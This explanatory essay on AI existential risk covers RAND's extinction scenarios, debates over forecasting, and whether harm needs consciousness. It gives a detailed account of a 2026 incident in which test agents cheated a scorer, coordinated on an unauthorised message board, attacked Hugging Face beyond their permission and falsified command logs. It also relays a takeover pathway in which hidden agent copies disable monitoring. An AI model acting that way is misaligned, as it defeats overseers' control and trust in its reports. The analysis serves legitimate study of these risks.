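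Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the resulting war might kill billions of people but would probably not cause human extinction. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease came closer to being an extinction threat. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 8,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill more than 999,999 of every million people. The RAND team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The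 RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), says the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

The climate scenario surprised the researchers. Carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases, some of which last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they were unsure what part AI would play.

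They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of the scenarios:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or missile launchers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid discovery;
- the ability to keep going after the people who maintain it had died.

They think none of this could happen by accident. Vermeer nevertheless says that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

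The study is useful to both sides. It shows how much sustained, hidden work extinction would take, which people who speak of AI "wiping us out" rarely explain. But its three sceptical researchers started with a hypothesis that is hard to disprove and could not quite defend it. They gave no probability, so the study is not evidence that the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million.

RAND also tested for a narrower outcome than many people fear. It would not count it as extinction if a few thousand people survived in bunkers, or if billions lived under machines they could never overrule, but either could still be an existential catastrophe. The report notes that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. It also considers combinations of methods, such as a less lethal disease followed by nuclear strikes on the survivors.

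Believers in extinction risk sometimes add that a superintelligent AI might find a method that no human has thought of. That is possible, but it makes their claim harder to test. Marcus makes the same complaint about people who never explain how AI would kill everyone.

### Would we have a chance to stop it?

An AI that needed chemical plants, launch systems and human helpers would probably have to get past many people, and several sceptics think this would give us enough opportunities to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues collect the main versions of this argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an indestructible doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues, writing in Noema, argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a sensible superintelligence would protect us much as we should protect the plants that make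 our oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice a computer killing them and turn it off.

Swoboda and colleagues combine these ideas in the "checkpoints" argument. Before AI could destroy us, we would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. People could choose differently at each point.

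They find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence could make money on the financial markets instead of waiting for people to supply resources. It could also hack into military networks that nobody had given it access to, and copy itself to computers around the world before anyone tried to turn it off. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that turning it off would itself cause a disaster.

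This reply depends heavily on their definition of a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A machine that is better than us at everything will also be better at getting past our defences, so Mueller could fairly call this omnipotence by definition. An actual system might be brilliant at hacking but poor at judging whom to trust, and then a guard who asks an awkward question could still stop it. An AI that hacked into a laboratory's computers would also still need someone to handle the test tubes. RAND's requirement that the AI survive without human maintainers gives this checkpoint more weight than Swoboda and colleagues do, because if the engineers die while power stations still need them, the AI will soon stop running too.

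An AI could wait until robots were able to do that work. But building enough robots to mine, build and repair everything would take a long time, and people would see it happening. They might not object, though, since they might welcome the robots.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to. Recognising the danger could be hard, because AI models have shown abilities that their developers didn't predict, and tools for explaining what happens inside a model can give plausible but wrong answers. Agreement could be hard too. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in a 2023 letter, which is some evidence that competition makes restraint difficult. (Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works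 for the institute.) The refusal is weaker evidence about how laboratories would behave in the face of an obvious danger, because many of the people who ignored the letter didn't believe there was one.

Schmidt's question also has a practical difficulty. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants knew about the attack, but a key need was to establish who or what was responsible, which they would have to know before they could tell which computer to turn off. Schmidt has since said that AI poses an existential risk, though he had malicious users in mind.

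### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give a broader reason to expect that there will be time to respond. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates the stages between an advance in the laboratory and its effect on society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and their use spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital may need to test a diagnostic program, train its staff, change its records system and settle who is liable for mistakes, and a better program doesn't necessarily speed any of this up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

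In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Many of the limits on its power lie in laws, organisations and the physical world, so it could not remove them by redesigning its own software. They also point out that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, made forecasts in 2021 that were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. His record supports their distinction between technical progress and its social effects, but it is also a reason not to dismiss his technical forecasts too quickly.

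Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that AGI marks no sudden change in what AI systems do or how they affect the world, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would be "not an actionable event". In 2024, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of human-machine "intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but were not worried by it, because the forecasting question defined parity by performance in graduate examinations.

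Someone can agree that AGI is a poor milestone and still think there are better ones. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, recommends naming the specific development that you expect to change things. One of her examples is the full automation of AI research, which could lead to the rapid self-improvement that Good described. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that even full automation leaves the outside limits in place. The disagreement is then about whether a much more capable AI could get around those limits, which a definition of AGI won't settle.

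One difficulty with using slow adoption as a reason not to worry about catastrophe is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and don't say how likely the worse ones are. Existential risk is about the worse ones. Most homeowners buy fire insurance even though they think their house probably won't burn down this year.

The other is that a danger can spread faster than a useful product. A hospital may take ten years to adopt an AI system, but a criminal can start using it on the day he downloads it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a critic who makes a similar distinction. He agrees that AI's economic effects so far look normal, but thinks that its unpredictable new abilities, especially in biology and hacking, set it apart from earlier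 technologies. They answer by defending resilience, which means preparing institutions to withstand and recover from harm. That may well be the right policy, but in defending it they concede that slow adoption alone doesn't protect us from everything.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) goes further than other critics and suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

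### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate how likely an AI existential catastrophe is. They consider three possible grounds for such an estimate.

Probability estimates usually rest on past experience. An insurer estimates your chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction by AI has no obvious reference class. People have tried the extinctions of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

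A well-tested theory can sometimes make up for missing experience. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how impacts become rarer as size increases. They can extend the pattern to larger asteroids, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nothing similar exists for AI, because the risk depends on inventions and political decisions instead of simple physics.

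That leaves the forecaster's judgement. You might trust it if she had a good record, as you would trust a weather forecaster if it rained on about seven of every ten days she gave a 70% chance of rain. But nobody can score a forecast of extinction. If it comes true, no one will be left to score it, and if it concerns the year 2100, we will have to wait until then. A good record in predicting elections may not carry over to something so different.

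Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's ordinary track record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecasters predicted events across the full range of probabilities, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better by one standard scoring method, and about a trillion by another.

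These figures make the problem look worse than it has to be, because most of the hundred million forecasts concern events on which the two people agree. A test that used only rare events would need far fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If she were right about the odds, the probability of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so we would have good reason to think she was exaggerating. The harder problem is finding 300 events that resemble losing control of a superintelligence. Without them, a forecaster who did well on floods and coups would still be guessing about AI.

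Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. One popular scoring method penalizes forecasters infinitely for giving 0% to an event that then happens, but only slightly for guessing somewhat high. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there may be biases in the other direction but choose not to examine them, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

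### How far apart the estimates are

The most careful forecasting exercise Narayanan and Kapoor know of is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. For months, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median forecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave numbers too small to see on a chart of the results.

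Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used past events to estimate the chance that AGI would cause extinction by 2070, which Narayanan and Kapoor say can't be done reliably. His estimates ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on which events he used and how he combined them. That range supports their doubts about precision, but it also counts against the view that history gives no grounds for concern. He found a much greater chance, between 5% and 60%, that AGI would gain control of the resources people now control, though many of those outcomes would leave people alive.

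Later estimates have not converged. Vermeer wrote in 2025 that forecasters often put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. In 2026 Hubinger put it above 10% within a decade. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the likelihood "unacceptably high" on the present course. These figures cover different periods and sometimes different events, so you can't simply average them. The same number can also mean different things to different people. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%.

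### What follows from not knowing

One of the essay's readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is negligible. Treating an unknown probability as zero is itself a precise estimate.

That is correct, but it tells a government less than it may seem to. Suppose a proposed restriction on AI would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, and would also delay new medicines and so cost a million lives. With a world population of eight billion, the expected number of lives saved is

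probability of extinction × 8,000,000,000 × 0.1.

Ignoring the different dates attached to the forecasts, the result depends on whose number you use:

| Probability of extinction | Source of the number | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Start of the top quarter of AI experts, 2022 | 96 million |
| 3% | Median AI expert, 2022 | 24 million |
| 0.38% | Median forecaster, 2022 | About 3 million |
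| 0.01% | Freitas Groff's lowest figure | 80,000 |
| 0.0001% | Invented for comparison | 800 |

The restriction prevents more deaths than it causes only if the probability is above 0.125%. Both medians from the tournament are above that threshold, but many of the forecasters gave lower probabilities, and we now have no evidence that could show they were wrong.

Some people would also count everybody who might live in the future. If there could be a million billion of them, even the bottom row rises from 800 lives to 100 million, and the restriction looks well justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs anything you might give up in this life. With large enough stakes, almost any probability above zero would justify the restriction, so the result no longer depends on evidence.

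The assumption that the restriction would cut the risk by a tenth is just as much of a guess. If the restriction raised the risk by a tenth instead, every life saved in the table would become a life lost, and a higher probability of extinction would make the policy worse. Narayanan and Kapoor believe restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. So people who seem to disagree about the size of the danger may actually disagree about which policies reduce it. The same reader objected that if the subject is as uncertain as Narayanan and Kapoor say, they can't be sure that restrictions would increase the risk either.

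Another reader pointed out that the probability depends on what people do. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit us if nobody tries to deflect it. There is no equivalent for AI, because companies already work on keeping their products under control, if only to sell them. When someone says the chance of doom is 5%, it is often unclear what preventive efforts they are assuming.

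Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise choosing policies that help across a range of estimates, including the possibility that the risk is negligible. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a similar approach at a meeting in Washington, where members of Congress and security experts looked for "no-regrets" measures to prepare for misuse and loss of control. This approach is sensible, but measures that everyone can accept may be too weak if the pessimists are right. Someone who thinks a 10% chance of extinction is realistic will regret having chosen only policies that a person who puts it at 0.01% would support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to go further and build the capability to halt dangerous AI work altogether.

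### What 2026 has changed

The break-in at Hugging Face is difficult to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's premise, in their 2025 guide, that AI's risks are realised when people deploy it and not when they develop it. The OpenAI agents did their damage during a test. If "deployment" includes any use of an agent with access to a network, the premise still holds, but it is less reassuring, because the hospitals, courts and regulators that are supposed to slow a technology down have no control over a laboratory's tests.

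The incident also weakens the idea that an AI can affect only the systems someone deliberately gave it access to. It provides less evidence about whether AI will develop goals of its own, because agents can break rules while carrying out an assigned task, and doing so once is not the same as pursuing a hidden aim for years.

Automated AI research matters because it is the usual explanation of how AI could quickly surpass us. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, lists one from August 2026 titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had given agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, and the "yet" in the title leaves open that agents could do such research later. Engineering used to be a large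 part of the job, so less remains to be automated, though what remains may be the hard part.

The physical obstacles that RAND identified mostly remain. To cause human extinction, an AI that can break into a company's computers would still have to run chemical plants in secret, reach people who have isolated themselves, and keep its power stations working without human engineers. The economic evidence also hasn't refuted the view that AI will spread slowly through the economy, as even Narayanan and Kapoor's critic acknowledged in May.

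Nothing that happened this year has provided a reference class for extinction. This year's events may have started to provide one for a smaller event, an AI agent escaping its developer's containment. If companies reported every such escape and the number of tests they ran, forecasters could estimate the probability of an escape from experience. They would still have to guess how likely an escaped agent is to become impossible to stop.

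## Whether large-scale harm requires consciousness or general intelligence

One reason people give for not worrying about an escaped agent is that it is only a program. Their argument goes something like this:

1. AI systems are not conscious, and they are not AGI.
2. Only something conscious or generally intelligent could threaten a whole society.
3. So AI systems can't threaten society.

People dispute the first premise. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, notes that some theories rule out consciousness in ordinary computer chips while others allow it, and that Geoffrey Hinton thinks today's language models already have it. But the second premise is false, so you can accept the first and reject the argument. The second sounds plausible mainly because it mixes up several properties: feeling things, intending harm, acting with little human direction, being good at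 many tasks, and affecting many people.

### What large harm needs

A virus has no mind. Yet if every infected person infects two others, a single case leads to

2³³ ≈ 8.6 billion

new infections in the 33rd round, which is more than the number of people alive. Real epidemics slow down because people become immune or stay at home, but viruses have killed many millions of people without being conscious of any of them.

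Harm can also occur without anyone intending it, as in a bank run. Suppose a bank keeps a tenth of its deposits in cash and has lent out the rest. If customers ask for more than a tenth of their money on the same day, the bank can't pay them all. Each customer only wants to rescue his own savings, and he hurries because the others do. The customers do have minds, so a bank run doesn't show that harm can occur without them.

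Large-scale harm doesn't require agency either. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, told Fox News that a contact in the technology business suspected superintelligence. International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* gives more ordinary explanations. Investigators linked the aviation agency's trouble to the installation of a router, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a problem with network capacity. None of these disruptions was a catastrophe, but a router can disrupt an aviation agency without making any choices. Agency matters more for how hard a harm is to stop, because an agent that fails one way may try another, which a faulty router can't do.

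Large-scale harm doesn't require general intelligence either. A virus does little except copy itself, and the trading programs in the 2010 Flash Crash, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, could do little except trade.

Harm can reach a large scale in several ways. A virus spreads by copying itself, a bank run grows as people react to each other, and a router failure affects everyone who depends on the router. AI systems can affect many people in all of these ways. Companies can run thousands of copies of one model, the copies can react to each other's output, and whole industries can come to depend on them.

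Copying also changes the pattern of mistakes. Suppose 1,000 bank clerks each have a 1% chance of accepting a new kind of forged document, and their mistakes are independent. On average ten will accept it, and there is practically no chance that they all will. Now suppose the banks replace the clerks with 1,000 copies of a model that all respond to the forgery in the same way. The average is the same,

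0.01 × 1,000 = 10,

but it now consists of a 99% chance that no copy accepts the forgery and a 1% chance that every copy does. The model doesn't have to be any worse than the clerks, or to want anything, for the banks to face a new risk of disaster.

### Why consciousness makes little difference

VanRullen quotes a thought experiment from *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Someone analyses a program, finds that running it will destroy the human race, and is then told that the program will also be conscious. Russell's answer to whether this should change the prediction is "It makes absolutely no difference." The danger comes from the program's competence at bringing about the result, whether or not it is aware of doing so.

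The example assumes that we can predict what the program will do by reading it. Nobody can do that with a large AI model, so learning that one was conscious might tell us something about its likely behaviour. VanRullen, of the French research agency CNRS, considers this possibility in more detail.

In his view, an AI's capability to eradicate humanity depends on its intelligence, which he takes to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, rather than on consciousness. He imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI conscious without changing its intelligence. If the AI was about as clever as a mouse before, it would still be about as clever as a mouse, and no better at causing human extinction.

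VanRullen doubts that today's models are conscious. A language model learns the word "chocolate" mostly from how it is used with other words, while people also know what chocolate looks, smells and tastes like. He thinks consciousness needs this connection between words, senses and actions, and that current models lack it. He admits that both assumptions are unproven, but his main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

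He describes two ways consciousness could still affect the risk indirectly. One is that a conscious AI might feel empathy for people and so be less inclined to hurt them. At least two companies aim to make AI conscious partly for this reason. This plan doesn't seem very safe, since people are conscious and capable of empathy but still built nuclear weapons.

The other is that some advanced abilities might be impossible without consciousness. This is probably the strongest case for thinking that unconscious AI can't threaten us. If AI can never be conscious, and the dangerous abilities require consciousness, then AI will never have them. But the candidates VanRullen mentions include general reasoning and thinking about one's own thinking, and AI agents can already do enough of both to plan break-ins. Either reasoning at that level doesn't need consciousness or the agents are already conscious,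 and neither helps the argument. Some more advanced ability could still turn out to need consciousness.

Consciousness matters a great deal to the separate question of whether people could wrong an AI by making it suffer. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) recommends approaching that question through valence, or whether a state would feel good or bad, because valence may be easier to study than consciousness itself. An AI that could suffer would deserve some protection, but we couldn't judge how dangerous it was from its capacity to suffer.

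### Harari on language

Even if AI needs neither feelings nor general intelligence to do great harm, it still needs some way to affect the world. In his Economist essay *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, the historian says he thinks language is enough, whereas earlier fears were about machines using physical means to kill, enslave or replace people.

Harari and his co-authors say that law, money, gods and nations all emerge from language, in a passage that the Hannah Arendt Center's *AI Devouring Human Culture* (2023) quotes. A statute is a text, and a bank moves money when it receives an instruction. Harari says AI can now use language better than the average person, so it has what he calls in *AI and the Future of Humanity* "the master key" to our institutions, "from banks to temples".

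The metaphor of a key makes language seem more powerful than it is. An AI doesn't need a body to send a bank an instruction or write a politician's speech, but influence also takes authority, money, an audience or somebody else's login details. A person can speak perfect English and still be unable to take money out of your account, because the bank requires your password. Billions of people have mastered a language, and very few of them have much influence over politics or finance.

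AI can make up for some of this with volume. A persuasive person can talk to a few people at a time, while one model can hold millions of conversations at once and tailor each of them. Experiments on persuasion provide more direct evidence than the metaphor does of how much this changes people's minds. Harari's argument does show that looking for robots or signs of inner life is a poor way to tell whether AI can affect an institution.

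### A powerful tool and its owners

Sceptics can accept all of this and reply that it makes AI a powerful but ordinary tool. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". On this view, if a tool hurts somebody, we should ask who built it, used it and failed to guard it.

The sceptics writing in Breakthrough Journal add that much of the worry about misalignment, meaning AI that acts against people's intentions, is incoherent. They point out that people call a model misaligned both when it obeys an instruction to make a biological weapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack a website. This use of the term seems more ambiguous than incoherent. Only the first model did what its user wanted, but both presumably did something their developer didn't want, so it helps to say whose intentions the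 model went against.

The point about responsibility is stronger. Gebru and her co-authors also made it in 2023. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf says the talk of "autonomy or intent" is convenient for OpenAI because it both excuses the company and makes its products look unstoppable.

However, someone can be responsible for something without being in control of it. A camper who leaves a fire burning in dry woods is responsible for the forest fire, but by evening it may be impossible to put out. Blaming him is fair and may make other campers more careful, but the fire brigade still needs to know how fast the fire is spreading.

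### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

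Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

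The agents began by cheating. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they got the flags. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attacks did not raise their scores.

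Investigators describe the agents as believing and wanting things. These words can refer to what an agent writes in its reasoning and then does, without implying that it feels anything.

Some of that reasoning is still uncomfortable to read. A summary by the research group MINT quotes an agent noting that it had permission to attack only its target, not Hugging Face. One agent declined to join in. Only three to six considered telling a human, and none did. Some agents gave up the chance to finish their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false records of the commands an agent had run. These were small tests, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents discussing such tampering were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

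The known damage was modest. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reports that the intruders reached several login credentials and a limited set of internal data, and that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although its authors say they noted any omission that was important to their conclusions. There was too much material for three people to read, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do much of the analysis. They say these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. That could have made the attack seem better organised than it was.

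There were other incidents of this kind. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. The agent never ran them, and OpenAI isn't sure why it wrote them.

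### Poor security or an early loss of control?

Many experts think the Hugging Face attack was mainly a failure of security. Alan Woodward, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the system had done what OpenAI asked and simply cheated. Newport argues similarly in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that the test is designed to measure the ability to break into servers, so he sees sloppiness rather than a surprising new capability. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that complex, tightly connected systems eventually tend to produce.

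OpenAI's own account contains a good deal of evidence for this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. So OpenAI had given extremely persistent agents problems that they perhaps couldn't solve honestly. During training, it had also unknowingly rewarded one of the models for complicated forms of cheating. OpenAI had systems that could monitor the agents' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It says these systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

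Others see the incident as an early loss of control. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) explains why she thinks it was more than halfway to an AI takeover. She compares it with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. She expects that within another six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. That group could then disable the company's monitoring, bring in newer models and gradually take over the work of building their successors. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

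Her "halfway" is an unmeasured judgement about severity. Each later step also requires a failure that hasn't happened yet, and people now have a reason to watch for it. But she gives a good reason not to rely on that. These agents made little effort to hide from humans, and a future group that tried to hide might not give us such a clear warning.

The two readings overlap. In the Hindustan Times article, a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The definition doesn't mention causes, so a company can lose control through poor security. The impossible tasks, the rewarded cheating and the missing monitors fit both readings, as does the fact that agents carried on after recognising that they were exceeding their permission. From the agents' behaviour, a security engineer would conclude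 that you should never rely on instructions to contain a program, while someone worried about takeover would conclude that telling an AI what we want may not be enough.

Poor security explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why agents with separate tasks worked for each other, or why they kept going for days after they had the flags. Training may explain this behaviour, in which case better security would contain the tendency without removing it. The agents were also hard to get rid of. OpenAI's security team unknowingly wiped an earlier message board in the first week of July, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

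However, most of the agents were still trying to get a good score on the test and, as far as anyone can tell, hadn't acquired lasting goals of their own. The attack also faded once a large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't describe any of them surviving a shutdown. Nobody independent has examined what happened next, when agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says the agents could have set up a hidden, lasting presence there, though he doubts that they did.

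Venkatesh Rao, in an essay he wrote partly with AI, sensibly separates the agents' planning from their goals. He thinks they clearly made their own plans and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented an independent final goal. Sceptics tend to conclude from the missing goal that this was an ordinary security failure, while people on the other side tend to go from the planning to talk of civilisations and power-seeking. OpenAI could help clarify the question by putting the same model in a properly isolated test to see whether it still looked for ways out, then running the badly isolated test on a model that had never been rewarded for cheating.

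Patel has described the agents as a series of "AI civilisations" whose members sacrificed themselves and felt excitement. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects that there is no good evidence of such feelings, and Dooms, in *VUB professor Ann Dooms in De Tijd*, also calls the framing anthropomorphic. They are probably right, but Hugging Face had to deal with the same break-in whether or not the agents felt anything.

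### Why this doesn't make extinction likely

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The swarm would not need to be conscious to do this. But such damage would fall far short of extinction, which an AI could cause only by overcoming the physical obstacles that RAND identified.

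Epidemics and bank runs show that something without a mind or a plan can do enormous damage. But an AI takeover would need a great deal of planning, so we can't use these examples to judge whether an AI could carry one out. The Hugging Face incident is more relevant, and it might reasonably raise your estimate of how likely AI systems are to pursue goals we didn't intend, or how likely we are to fail to control them. None of the four premises of the argument for existential risk involves consciousness, so learning only that no AI will ever feel anything would be no reason to lower your estimate of that risk.

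## Persuasion at scale and its effects on political opinion

Harari's idea that AI can gain influence through language is partly testable, because researchers have measured how far chatbots change people's political opinions. The effects in experiments are fairly large, but it is harder to say whether they could change who governs a country, because a campaign has to do much more than persuade one person in a single conversation.

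### From one voter to an election

A campaign with a persuasive chatbot has to reach voters and get them to talk to it. The conversation has to change their minds enough to affect how they vote, and the change has to last until election day while rival campaigns tell the same people the opposite. Experiments avoid most of these difficulties because researchers recruit willing participants and usually ask for their opinions right after the conversation.

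Suppose five million people are going to vote, and 5% of them have a conversation with a campaign's chatbot. If the campaign's support among those people rises by 3 percentage points, its share of the whole vote rises by

0.05 × 3 = 0.15 percentage points,

or 7,500 votes. If all 7,500 voters switch from the only rival, the rival loses as many votes as the campaign gains, so the gap between them changes by 15,000. That is enough to overturn a lead of 10,000 votes, but not a lead of 100,000.

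A small effect can occasionally decide an election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. But most elections aren't that close, and a campaign can't always tell in advance which ones will be. If the country votes by district, many of the 7,500 votes may also fall in districts where the result was never in doubt.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

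*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by AI. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the three experiments produced 76,977 responses on 707 issues.

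The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved average opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. This figure is the average shift along the opinion scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Someone who goes from 20 to 32 on the scale still disagrees with the statement.

Using bigger models or tailoring arguments to each voter made little difference to persuasion, although people often worry about both. Hackenburg and his colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had refined them differently after their initial training. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion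 using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

The two teams' results differ on whether conversation helps. Argyle and her colleagues found no clear advantage over a generic message, but in the British experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants in which written messages alone changed some minds, on subjects as divisive as a ban on assault weapons.

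Giving people a lot of information was the most persuasive strategy in the British experiments. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to moral values and a technique used by door-to-door canvassers both did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

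The models that made the most claims also tended to make more false ones. Across all the conversations, an automated check rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% as accurate when the model was told to focus on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods are probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to make things up made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

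A campaign that wants to win still has a reason to choose the model that makes the most claims, and voters may not notice the false ones. In a later study by some of the same researchers, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied.

A campaign wouldn't need a leading company's best model either. Hackenburg and his colleagues had a small, freely available model draft at least 12 versions of each reply, and trained a second model to choose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an older version of GPT-4o. So if the large companies stopped their chatbots from campaigning, somebody with a modest budget could probably get around the restriction.

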